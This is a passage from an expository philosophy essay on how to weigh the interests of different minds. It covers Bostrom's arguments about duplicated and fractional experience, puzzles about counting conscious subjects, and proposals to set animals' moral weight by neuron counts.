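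People who want to use degrees of consciousness to rank animals usually assume that humans will come out on top. *Artificial Persons* also warns that humans would rank below an AI system that was more sentient than they are, whatever that would mean. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that engineers could easily build systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of logic gates, even a simple one, could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Someone who sets *c* by Φ would then have to give slight discomfort in the grid, if it could feel any, more weight than equally slight discomfort in a person. If the grid were large enough, they would have to give its slight discomfort more weight than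 the person's agony.

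## Can there be more or less of the same experience?

Even if no creature is more conscious than another, there can be more or less of an experience. Two people with the same headache have more headache between them than one person has. Real headaches always differ a little, though, and the case of two identical brains is harder. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagined two brains that match atom for atom and are in the same conscious state, and asked whether they have two experiences or one.

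Bostrom uses "Duplication" for the view that two brains in identical states give rise to two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that they give rise to only one. If Unification is true, the second brain adds nothing to the experience the first already supports. Both views concern the number of experiences rather than the number of people. Someone might think that one person could have two identical experiences at once, or that two people could share one.

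### Why two brains have two experiences

Both sides agree on where every atom is, but Bostrom argues that their dispute is not just about words, because the answer affects what people ought to do. Suppose a scientist is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy adds a second severe pain. If Unification is true, it adds none, so concern about pain gives the scientist no reason to stop. Unification would also make torture less wrong, or not wrong at all, if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist somewhere else.

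Such copies may well exist. Bostrom thought it quite likely that the universe is infinite. Random processes have a tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe every possible brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause or prevent any pain, because each possible pain would exist exactly once whatever anyone did.

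Unification would also undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. If the true temperature is 2.7, such readings are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But if identical experiences count only once, wrong readings are no rarer than right ones, and a reading is no evidence of the true temperature.

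Bostrom has another argument, which avoids the possible objection that the facts about minds don't have to suit our ethics or our science. On Unification, whether your brain produces any experience depends on what happens in distant galaxies. It might produce its first experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter in each brain has changed ends. No single swap moves you across the table, but you seem to end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, however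 we solve it.

Duplication does not require physicalism, because a property dualist can say that a law of nature gives each brain its own experience. Bostrom assumes only that a powerful enough computer running the right program would in fact be conscious, not that it would be conscious in every possible world.

### Splitting a computer with an insulator

To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer with copper wires that runs a conscious mind and a simulated world for it to live in. He then splits a wire in four steps:

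1. Signals pass along the wire as usual.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Doing the same to every wire, memory register and logic gate (a part that performs one simple logical operation) produces two computers running the same program.

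If Duplication is true, the process starts with one stream of experience and ends with two. Bostrom concludes that the doubling happens when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane through the computer changes nothing, and moving apart two computers that already work independently does not create a mind.

The insulation leaves the actual current unchanged but changes what would happen in other circumstances. If something blocked the upper half of an uninsulated wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, so each half works alone and the two computers could respond differently to different inputs. In philosophers' terms, the insulation removes a counterfactual dependence between the halves.

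Tomasik explains in *Is brain size morally relevant* that some people draw a very different lesson from this case. Sliding in a sheet of insulation seems too small a change to double the amount of experience. If the amount stays the same, each half has half as much experience as the original and differs from it only in having thinner wires. So a computer with thick wires would have twice as much experience as one with thin wires, and a large brain might have more than a small one that did the same thing.

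On Bostrom's account, this inference fails at the start because the amount of experience doubles. The original computer has one stream of experience, and so does each of its thinner successors. Tomasik (2013) points out that consciousness, unlike energy, is not subject to a conservation law. He also argues that thickness shouldn't matter because a mind could not tell from the inside how thick its wires were, but he recognises that this test assumes we already know how many minds there are. A mind also could not tell from the inside whether it had an identical twin, yet on Bostrom's view the twin doubles the amount of pain.

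Likewise, if a large brain uses many neurons to send a signal that a small brain sends with one, the extra neurons need not add any experience. Bostrom considers a computer in which every gate has a duplicate but the outputs of each pair merge before the next step. This doesn't duplicate any experience, because a single gate does too little to support one. If larger stretches of the circuit ran separately for long enough, fragments of the experience would begin to exist twice.

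Paul Almond, whom Tomasik quotes, takes the contrary view that, other things being equal, a mind has more value if its hardware has more redundancy. A thick wire is redundant because it could lose some copper and still carry the signal. Suppose value is proportional to redundancy, and a computer's wires are thick enough to split into ten. Splitting them turns one mind into ten on Bostrom's view, but on this version of Almond's view the computer was already worth ten computers with thin wires, so the split makes no moral difference. This avoids a sudden jump in value, but it means that thicker wires alone would make a computer's pain matter more.

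Bostrom's view also has the odd consequence that a switch could double the number of conscious minds without adding any matter. *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a computer that runs on water, where a stream stands for 1 and no stream for 0. In one type of gate, two jets collide and fall into a cup only if both are flowing. The switch could push a thin sheet through all the pipes and gates, making two identical computers, and pull it out to join them again.

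Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that computational theorists must either accept such tricks or allow that the boundaries between minds are ambiguous. Bostrom's reasoning favours accepting them. If the program is in pain, flipping the switch doubles the suffering with very little effort, and is therefore a serious wrong.

### Unreliable gates and 0.85 of a mind

The insulation might also let signals across at random. There is one computer if every signal crosses and two if none does. Bostrom asks whether there might be 1.78 experiences when only some signals cross. He finds that the same puzzle can arise with a single computer.

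An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines a gate that does this only 99 percent of the time. Its 99 percent tendency to get the answer right is a basic property of the gate, not the result of a reliable mechanism that occasionally breaks down. If a program needs 1,000 gate operations, a computer built from such gates has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 23,000, of getting them all right. But on a lucky run, it goes through exactly the same states as a reliable machine running a conscious mind, which raises the question of whether anyone is conscious on that run.

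Bostrom imagines a series of computers whose gates become less and less reliable. At 50 percent reliability, every gate's output is random, so a run that looks like the program does so only by luck. At almost 100 percent, the computer surely does run the program, since real computers are not perfectly reliable either. He finds it implausible that full experience would give way to none at some exact reliability, such as 83.2 percent. The experience would not disappear piece by piece either, because every gate is equally unreliable and there is no reason for one piece to go before another. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly as reliability falls, so a system might produce 0.85 of a mind.

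If the quantity of a pain fell from 1 to 0.3, the pain would feel exactly the same. According to Bostrom, there would be less pain in the same sense as when only one subject has a pain that two subjects had before. A quantity of 0.85 doesn't mean that a mind is missing 15 percent of its memories or that it has an 85 percent chance of existing. Bostrom gives no formula for turning a gate's reliability into a number of minds.

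Alternatively, it may be indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program at all. Bostrom replies that we could adopt fractions of an experience as a more precise way to describe cases that our ordinary concept of a mind leaves unsettled. But his argument against an exact cut-off supports indeterminacy just as well. Someone who already accepts borderline cases of consciousness may see no need for a new kind of quantity.

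Bostrom's quantity also differs from how conscious a creature is. For Lee, any difference in degree of consciousness must affect what it is like to be the creature, but Bostrom's quantity can vary without affecting this. Bostrom considers calling the quantity "intensity" but warns that this could mislead, because a more intense pain does feel different.

In the earlier formula, quantity would be a further factor, *n*:

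how much a pain counts = *n* × *c* × intensity × duration

With *c* at 1, a pain of intensity 6 that lasts ten minutes counts for 60. The total is 120 if two identical brains have it and 51 if only 0.85 of a mind has it. This is consistent with giving equal weight to equal pains, since the 120 is the sum of two pains that count for 60 each.

A fractional *n* could justify giving a mouse less moral weight only if the mouse's brain produced less than one full experience at a time. Bostrom does not claim that any animal's brain does. Differences between species certainly affect what experience is like, as do the changes when someone falls asleep. Bostrom thinks they may also affect the quantity of experience, but that this isn't obvious.

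### Fading qualia

Bostrom uses fractional quantities of experience to challenge an argument by Chalmers. Although Chalmers is a property dualist, he thinks any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects that connects its parts, inputs and outputs.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out Chalmers's reasoning. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Robot has the same functional organisation as Dave, but with silicon chips instead of neurons. Imagine a series of cases between the two, in which chips replace Dave's neurons one at a time and each chip does exactly what the neuron did. If Robot feels nothing, consciousness must disappear somewhere along the series.

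If experience disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron takes someone from a vivid experience to none. Chalmers thinks this would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other. If experience fades, someone partway through the replacement, called Joe, sees only tepid pink where Dave sees bright red. But Joe's brain works just like Dave's, so he sincerely reports bright red and can't notice his mistake. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that Robot is conscious after all.

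John Searle imagined a worse case, in which the patient realises he is going blind but hears his own voice report that he can see a red object. Both versions assume that the character of the experience changes. Bostrom suggests that only its quantity might change. Joe's red would be as bright as Dave's, so Joe would be right about how bright it is, but there would be less of the experience.

Mogensen objects that this doesn't explain how the series ends. If the character of the experience never changes, Robot has the experience too. If it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, a vivid experience has vanished suddenly. Bostrom could reply that very little vanishes at that step if the quantity has already fallen almost to zero, but he would still need a reason to think that silicon reduces the quantity. The case of the unreliable gates doesn't provide one, because the chips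 are as reliable as the neurons. Bostrom himself says that he has weakened one argument for Chalmers's principle but hasn't shown that the principle is false.

Mogensen's own reply relies on vagueness. Suppose an experience is a pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is definitely not a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. So there is no point at which someone is definitely conscious and badly mistaken about what they feel.

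But if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first, Joe might keep his other experiences and fail to notice that he can't see anything. To avoid this result, Mogensen must also assume holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, Joe's remaining neurons would still belong to the same overall pattern and would not support a smaller experience by themselves. It is indeterminate whether that pattern is conscious.

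Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. Many people who reject it think activity in one small region of the brain can be conscious by itself. Mogensen points out that such activity might not be available for introspection, so their view also casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that rational people can usually tell what they are experiencing.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On their view, Joe's experience must stop at a particular neuron. Mogensen offers them another comparison to show how an experience might disappear without first becoming dull. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the sentence fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left.

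### Too many subjects

Counting experiences is easier when it is clear where one brain ends and another begins. But even a single brain has fuzzy edges, and the philosopher Peter Unger argued, starting with the example of a cloud, that this makes it hard to count subjects. A cloud has no exact boundary, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets in the same place are equally good candidates for being the cloud. This raises the question of whether there are millions of clouds.

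The puzzle is more troubling for people than for clouds, because nobody's interests depend on how many clouds there are. Segal presents the argument in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*. If a person is a material thing, some collection of particles makes up that person. Many other collections differ from it by only a few particles, and they make up almost identical objects. If the person is conscious, so are those objects. Therefore, there are millions of conscious subjects wherever we thought there was one. Each is nearly the whole person, so this differs from the possibility, which Rethink Priorities has assessed, that a brain has separate conscious parts.

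Giving equal weight to every subject's interests would favour large bodies enormously, with strange results. In an example of Simon's that Segal reports, someone must choose who should receive a kidney. On this view, other things being equal, it should go to the person with the larger surface area, because more particles at the edge means more overlapping subjects to save. If 20 particles could each be either in or out, there are 2²⁰ possible collections, or about a million, and with 30 particles there are about a billion.

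A substance dualist can avoid this problem by identifying the subject with a soul, which remains one thing even though the brain's edges are fuzzy. Segal notes that some philosophers have discussed a similar problem for souls, so this advantage is open to dispute. Property dualists think people are material things, so they can't give the same answer and are in the same position as physicalists on this question.

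One reply is that the puzzle arises from a vague word. Where there seems to be one tree, many collections of particles are candidates, but every acceptable way of making the word "tree" precise picks out exactly one of them. So there is definitely one tree, even though none of the candidates is definitely that tree. Segal doubts that this works for "conscious", which does not seem vague. Philosophers who accept borderline cases of consciousness will disagree, but Segal thinks the reply faces other obstacles. Whether something is conscious may depend only on what is inside it, and each person's thought "I" may refer to one definite thing.

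Luke Roelofs replies instead that we should count almost identical subjects as one when deciding whom to help. Segal finds it overwhelmingly plausible that each distinct subject should count.

Bostrom's test for duplication suggests another reply. The overlapping subjects share nearly all their neurons, and no insulation separates them, so they don't run independent computations. By that test, they share one pain instead of having a million. If what matters is how much pain there is, the kidney patient's surface area is irrelevant unless every subject who shares the pain has a separate claim to relief.

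### When there is no whole number of subjects

There may be no definite number of conscious subjects. *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) defines a subject as a bundle of experiences that belong together. For example, someone who tastes a cake while remembering a childhood holiday has both experiences in one bundle. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that such bundles need not come in whole numbers, and that the ease of counting them in humans may be an accident of vertebrate biology.

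Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two ways in which the number of subjects could fall between zero and one. It could be indeterminate whether there is a subject, or there could be a definite fraction of one. If a workspace of size 1,000 produces no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 produces exactly one, we might assign a number between 0 and 1 to a workspace of size 1,500, but that number need not be 0.5. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction, and they argue only that at least one of the two possibilities occurs.

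Schwitzgebel and Nelson's fractional subjects also differ from Bostrom's. In his case, 0.3 of a pain feels just like a whole one, but they say there is no one determinate thing it is like to be a subject between zero and one. So we can't treat such a subject as having a smaller quantity of a familiar pain.

The number of subjects can also fall between one and many. Roelofs imagines joining two brains, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. Each connection makes so little difference that it is hard to believe any one of them turns two subjects into one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe an artificial system with a computer in orbit and 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor. There may be one subject if the links between them are dense enough, and 201 if they are sparse. At intermediate densities, calling the system 101 subjects would wrongly suggest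 something like 101 separate people.

Bundles of experiences might also overlap. Two aliens whose brains share a little tissue might each have a million experiences of their own and share just one, the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. If they instead shared a million experiences, and the bundles differed only in that one included a green dot and the other a red dot, this would be more like one slightly divided subject. If the first arrangement gradually turned into the second, at some stage there would plausibly be neither determinately one subject nor determinately two.

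It is hard to imagine what it would be like to be at a stage where experiences are not fully unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this is paradoxical, because we would have to combine those experiences in one unified act of imagination. Schwitzgebel made a similar argument about borderline consciousness.

Suppose the aliens share a toothache instead of the sound of a motor, so that two subjects feel one toothache. Someone who gives equal weight to equal pains could count it once, while someone who gives equal weight to every sufferer would count it twice. As the brains fuse, the toothache can stay the same while the number of sufferers becomes indeterminate. Giving every sufferer equal weight would then no longer settle how much the toothache counts.

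## If minds are computations, what should set their moral weight?

A mouse and a person are two separate subjects, so puzzles about how to count subjects give no reason to favour the person. Someone who thinks that minds are computations and that the person's pain counts for more has to point to some difference in how the two minds are built. Tomasik assumes that such differences matter in his remark about "dualist confusion". He and others have tried to explain why they might matter and to quantify them.

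### Why a more complex mind might count for more

Tomasik thinks of consciousness as a cluster of abilities, such as learning, remembering, combining information and thinking about one's own thoughts. He pictures a creature's degree of consciousness as a sum with one term for each ability. If a dog remembers more than a bee and learns in more ways, the dog's total is higher.

This reasoning depends on the cluster view. If being conscious is instead like computing a factorial, which a program either does or doesn't do, complexity matters only as evidence that a creature is conscious. A complex brain may be more likely to run the right computation, but once we knew the creature was conscious, its brain's complexity would not make its pain count for more.

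Even on the cluster view, some of the abilities in the sum may have little to do with suffering. A better memory for places might make a bird a clearer example of a conscious creature without making its broken wing hurt more. In Tomasik's analogy, someone who valued the success of companies for its own sake might care more about General Electric than about a two-person start-up, because General Electric is more of a company. This analogy may be a reason to give a complex mind more weight as a whole, but it leaves open how much a single injury to that mind matters.

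The podcaster Robert Wiblin proposed an argument that does not need a list of abilities. In it, a creature called Mouse+ has the same brain as another called Mouse, plus a lot of extra machinery, so it can do everything Mouse can do and much more. It seems the extra features should count for something, so Mouse+ should matter at least slightly more. Tomasik calls this a dominance argument, after the game theory term for a strategy that is never worse than another and sometimes better.

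If the extra machinery lets Mouse+ enjoy music, Mouse+ has more to lose by dying. But if both animals stub a toe, this ability need not make the pain worse for Mouse+, just as a person's other experiences need not add to a pain. A human brain also isn't a mouse brain with additions, since mice hear sounds that are too high for people. The argument also doesn't establish how much more Mouse+ should count.

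A third argument appeals to how much processing happens at once. Humans have about a thousand times as many neurons as rodents. Hedonic hotspots, small brain regions that amplify pleasure, take up about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents, also a thousandfold difference. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne finds it plausible that humans have a much greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons.

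Some evidence fits this idea. Tomasik noted in 2009 that the brain devotes far more neurons to the hands than to the back, and that touch feels finer and somewhat more intense on the hands. Painkillers reduce the number of pain signals that reach the brain, and the pain gets weaker. But both comparisons are within one brain, and a tiny brain that receives only a few pain signals may also receive little else to compete with them.

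He also drew on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that strong feelings use energy, so animals evolve only as much feeling as they need to make them act. Mice and people both have to eat, mate and avoid danger. If Ng is right, it is unclear why people would have evolved vastly stronger feelings than mice to motivate the same behaviour.

### Counting neurons

Counting neurons is an easy way to turn these ideas into numbers. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested weighing animals' interests by their number of neurons. He meant this only as a rough guide.

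If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, a human with 100 billion neurons outweighs a bee with 950,000 by about 105,000 to 1. Other formulas give very different results. The table shows, for four of them, how many chickens or bees would equal one human in moral weight, assuming a chicken has 220 million neurons.

| Weight is proportional to | Chickens per human | Bees per human |
|---|---|---|
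| number of neurons | 455 | 105,000 |
| square root of the number | 21 | 324 |
| the number to the power 2/5 | 12 | 102 |
| logarithm of the number | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, shows how such a ratio would affect a decision. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, and a human has 86 billion neurons, to use a more exact figure, then a human has about 390 times the weight of a chicken. One policy raises the welfare of ten people by two points each, and another raises the welfare of 5,000 chickens by two points each. The people gain 20 points. Shriver gives the chickens' weighted gain as 12.82 and concludes that the first policy is better, but this omits multiplying by the two points each chicken gains. The correct figure is about 25.6, so the second policy is better even on a formula that strongly favours humans.

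Tomasik prefers an exponent below 1, which makes moral weight grow more slowly than the number of neurons. One of his reasons is that only neurons involved in suffering should count, and a human brain probably uses a larger share of its neurons for other things. Larger bodies also need more neurons to control them.

Small brains may also use their neurons more efficiently. Tomasik compares a bee's brain to the software in a hearing aid, which has to run on very little hardware, and a human brain to a bulky system full of old code. Biologists have counted 59 distinct behaviours in honeybee workers, 22 in moose and 123 in bottlenose dolphins. Simulations suggest that counting and simple forms of attention need few neurons. Much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats the same circuits, which adds detail and precision but not necessarily new abilities.

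These reasons support an exponent below 1, but not 2/5 in particular. Tomasik got 2/5 from his intuition that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, and 100,000 to the power 2/5 is 100. A bee has about as many neurons as a cockroach, so the ratio of about 100 to 1 for bees mostly repeats the judgement he started with. Since he said "at most", any exponent between 0 and 2/5 would fit his intuition.

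Any exponent below 1 also implies that the same neurons count for more when divided among smaller animals. One human brain has as many neurons as about 105,000 bees. With an exponent of 2/5, those bees would together count for as much as about 1,000 people. If the brain were divided into its 100 billion separate neurons, the formula would make them together matter about four million times as much as the person. Disconnected neurons presumably feel nothing, so the formula must fail at some point. Tomasik offers it only as an approximation for ordinary animals.

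The formulas can give surprising totals even for ordinary animals. Ants and termites probably outnumber farmed land animals by hundreds of thousands to one. Suppose there are 100,000 insects for each chicken, and each insect has 100,000 neurons. Together, the insects have about 45 times the chicken's moral weight on the linear formula and 4,600 times with an exponent of 2/5, before any discount for the chance that insects feel nothing. People who choose a low exponent so that cows count only a little more than chickens may not expect it to give insects so much weight.

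### A brain made of insect-sized parts

Tomasik has another argument for an exponent below 1, at least for single injuries. He imagines a human brain as a million parts, each with 100,000 neurons, about as many as a small insect has. At any moment, 100,000 of the parts are suffering in some minimal sense. A punch in the face raises that number to 200,000, so it makes another 100,000 of the million parts suffer.

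He takes this to suggest that the harm of an injury grows as the number of parts to the power 5/6, because a million to the power 5/6 is 100,000. But one brain cannot show how harm changes with size. If an injury affects an extra tenth of the parts in a brain of any size, the harm is simply a tenth of the number of parts. The exponent is then 1, with a smaller constant in front. Both formulas agree about the human brain and disagree about smaller ones:

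| Parts in the brain | Extra parts suffering if the share is always a tenth | Extra parts suffering if the exponent is 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

To get an exponent of 5/6, Tomasik needs the affected share to fall as brains get larger, from all of an insect's brain to about a third of a brain with a thousand parts and a tenth of a human's. When a rat hurts itself, many of its brain's subsystems keep passing information along as before, whereas an insect's whole brain may respond to an injury. This is a reason to expect some fall, but it does not show that the share falls at the rate he needs, because it might drop to a tenth as soon as a brain has several specialised parts and then stay there.

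The model also gives a different result for a whole life. An insect that suffers a tenth of the time suffers for one minute in every ten. If a tenth of the million parts in a human brain are suffering at any moment, the same ten minutes contain a million times as much suffering. So Tomasik thinks moral weight may grow almost in proportion to brain size when we ask how much a creature's existence matters, but more slowly when we ask about one injury.

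He admits that the figures are contrived. The model also fits poorly with his preferred ratio, because even the 5/6 exponent makes a punch to a person 100,000 times as bad as an injury to an insect. He gives an insect more weight than a part of a human brain with the same number of neurons, because the insect acts on its own and has more independent abilities.

### Could parts of a brain be conscious?

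If insect-sized parts of a brain can suffer, a human brain may contain many subjects besides the one who talks. Rethink Priorities has assessed this idea, which it calls the conscious subsystems hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, some parts of a brain have experiences that the person as a whole cannot access or report. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
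2. Anything that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.
3. Therefore, some parts of a brain are conscious.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block supports the second premise. In it, a billion people in China use radios to do the work of the neurons in a single brain. If the whole network became conscious, the people in it would presumably remain conscious too. Global workspace theory provides one reason to accept the first premise. A part of a brain can broadcast information to all of its smaller parts, and it is hard to say why only a broadcast to the whole brain should produce experience.

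The hypothesis could matter even if it is improbable, because the numbers are so large. Suppose that there is one subsystem for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain would contain about 400. If we give each premise a probability of 0.2, the chance that both are true is 0.04, and the expected number of subjects in a human brain is about 17:

0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

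A human brain could contain 8.6 million subsystems of 10,000 neurons each. Even if we give each premise a probability of 0.05, and the claim that such small subsystems are conscious a probability of 0.05 as well, the expected number of conscious subsystems is about 1,076.

Rethink Priorities uses these probabilities as illustrations and does not give a figure of its own. It thinks the claims behind the hypothesis deserve very low probabilities and recommends not acting on the hypothesis for now.

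One of its objections is to the first premise. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious because of how it relates to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. The fact that a fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons is no reason to think that 200,000 neurons in a human brain relate to one another as the fly's do. The fly's brain evolved to run a whole animal, whereas each part of a human brain evolved to contribute to a larger system.

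Rethink Priorities also warns against misreading theories of consciousness. Researchers often look for brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. If they find that a certain kind of feedback between brain areas accompanies such reports, they have learned something about creatures that can report their experiences, but they have not shown that every system with similar feedback is conscious.

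The two halves of the brain are better candidates for separate conscious subjects than small patches of tissue are, because people who have lost one half can still say they are conscious. But counting the halves separately would add only one or two subjects per brain, and other vertebrates' brains also have two halves.

If the hypothesis were true, it would favour humans less than it may seem to, because animals would have conscious subsystems too. With a probability of 0.2 at each of the three steps, and subsystems of 10,000 neurons, the expected number of subjects is about 68,800 in a human brain and 177 in a chicken's, which is almost the same as the ratio of their neuron counts. If 10,000 neurons are enough for consciousness, tiny animals are also more likely to be conscious. Rethink Priorities points out that the average human body carries roughly two million mites, which together have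 about one percent as many neurons as the person's brain.

Large numbers can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps small brains have the most intense feelings because they cannot control them. This idea is speculative too, but anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge numbers has to include it in the calculation.

### Do more neurons mean more suffering?

Without conscious subsystems, someone who sets moral weight by neuron count needs another reason to think that extra neurons increase suffering. Shriver assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, and finds surprisingly few explicit arguments for this link.

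Shriver describes a network of eight neurons in which one sends a signal directly to another, then replaces that connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network still turns the same inputs into the same outputs, and it is implausible that having 62.5 percent more neurons gives it 62.5 percent more moral weight. Real brains tend to get rid of neurons that do nothing useful, so extra neurons normally do add something. But the example suggests that moral weight depends on what neurons add rather than on how many there are.

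We also cannot treat each neuron as carrying a small amount of suffering by itself, because whether a neuron is part of a pain depends on the larger circuit. The same neuron, receiving and sending the same kinds of signal, could form part of a circuit for pain, pleasure or neither.

Brain scans don't show a simple relationship between the amount of brain activity and the amount of pain. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues used machine learning to tell from a scan whether someone was in physical pain, with over 90 percent accuracy. The method relied on lower activity in some places as well as higher activity in others. Two people who both rate their pain eight out of ten may also have very different scans. Findings on brain volume are also mixed. In one study, repeated painful stimulation increased grey matter in some areas, but chronic pain often goes with thinner tissue in regions linked to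 pain.

This evidence is weaker for comparisons between species. Humans all have roughly similar numbers of neurons, so a relationship that doesn't show up among people might still show up between a person and a bee. But the case for that relationship would have to rest on something other than comparisons among people.

Some people might defend using neuron counts to set moral weight because animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent. Shriver doubts both that neuron counts track intelligence closely and that intelligence adds moral weight. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so weighting animals in proportion to neuron count would give an elephant the weight of three people. Bees do surprisingly sophisticated things with few neurons. Hardly anyone thinks that a child's pain counts for less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test, and intelligence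 may even help people cope with suffering.

Extra neurons might make experience richer. But one person may taste more in a blueberry than another and enjoy it just as much, so if only enjoyment matters, the richer taste adds nothing. A finer sense of how good or bad things feel is more relevant. The philosopher Henry Shevlin distinguishes two possible effects: it might add steps between the same best and worst feelings, like adding millimetre marks to a ruler marked in centimetres, or it might push those feelings further apart, like lengthening the ruler. Only the second would let an animal suffer more, and Shriver sees no particular reason to expect it.

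Another possibility is that extra neurons make an experience bigger. Opening a second eye widens the visual field, and an ache in both arms is worse than an equally strong ache in one. If a person's field of experience is larger than a mouse's, pain that fills the person's field might be worse than pain that fills the mouse's. But location may be part of only the sensory side of pain, not its unpleasantness. If the brain produces a single overall feeling of unpleasantness, a larger map of the body wouldn't necessarily make the pain worse.

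Shriver suggests that the number of neurons matters, if at all, as a rough guide to how much relevant information a brain can process in a given time. This capacity also depends on how fast neurons fire, how densely they connect and how much energy they have, and nobody can yet measure all of this for a whole brain. Neuron counts are easy to use only because they leave out these other factors. Shriver still thinks using them is better than giving animals no weight, as economists usually do. Rethink Priorities recommends combining them with evidence of each species' relevant abilities.

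### Physical size and the size of a program

Counting neurons also raises the question of why we should count neurons rather than atoms or grams. Tomasik imagines two machines that run the same program, one made of Lego and the other of a tiny number of atoms. If each controlled a robot, the robots would behave identically. He is inclined to give the machines roughly equal moral weight. The computational view supports this because it ties consciousness to the computation, not the material.

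Someone might reply that the Lego machine contains enough material to build millions of the tiny ones. Tomasik answers that what matter could become is different from what it is. We could in principle rearrange a universe in which one small creature stubs its toe into one with an astronomical number of stubbed toes, but that doesn't make the actual stubbed toe a catastrophe.

Bulk is also a problem if we count steps of computation instead of pieces of matter, because one program can take many more steps than another to do the same task. To put 1,000 names in alphabetical order, the bubble sort method may need about 500,000 comparisons, while quicksort typically needs about 11,000. If two minds differed only in which method they used to sort their memories, it would be odd for pain to count for far more in the mind with the slower method. As Tomasik noted in 2009, an efficient program lets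 a given machine run more copies, but that is a reason to count the copies rather than to give each one more weight.

We could instead count how many conscious perceptions a program produces, but it isn't always clear how. Suppose a brain receives signals with the values 3, 1, −4 and 2. If one part adds the first two and makes the result available to awareness, and another part does the same with the last two, there seem to be two perceptions. If the brain adds all four before making the result available to awareness, there seems to be one. The count depends on where awareness begins, and Tomasik thinks people choose where to draw that line.

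### Is there a right answer?

Tomasik takes these difficulties as a sign that there is no correct measure to find. In his view, a brain contains many processes that influence one another, but no separate quantity of suffering to count. He thinks judgements about how much a creature suffers are partly moral, so he regards the choice between neurons, abilities and individuals as a moral one too. He is inclined to give some weight to brain size and some to the fact that each animal is a single agent.

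Some choices are still more sensible than others. Someone who adopts an exponent of 2/5 and then learns what it implies about heaps of neurons has a reason to change the formula, even if no fact about suffering makes it wrong. Tomasik also thinks ethics should be about what matters to other creatures, not which formula people find elegant.

A realist about suffering can accept that it is a physical process and still think there is a fact about how much of it there is. Temperature is purely physical, and people do not decide how hot a cup of tea is. Likewise, when an injection dulls someone's toothache, the pain seems to get weaker regardless of what anyone cares about. If one person's pain has a definite strength, it would be strange if a mouse's pain did not. Scientists may not know how to compare the two pains, but tea was hotter than ice before people could measure temperature accurately.

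A realist about suffering has to say what corresponds to temperature. Physicists can define temperature precisely, and different thermometers give the same reading. No one has a similar definition of the strength of a pain, and the proposed measures give estimates for bees that differ by a factor of tens of thousands. This may be only because the science is at an early stage. Realism also doesn't settle how much a pain matters morally. Even if we knew that two pains were equally strong, someone like Kagan could still deny that they count equally.

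*Welfare and moral weights* argues for an intermediate view, on which there are facts about suffering but comparisons of welfare between individuals can be vague, and are vaguer the more the individuals differ. There might be a fairly exact answer to which of two sisters has the worse headache, a rough answer for a person and a dog, and hardly any answer for a person and a bee. Some weights for the bee would still be definitely wrong, but many would be acceptable.

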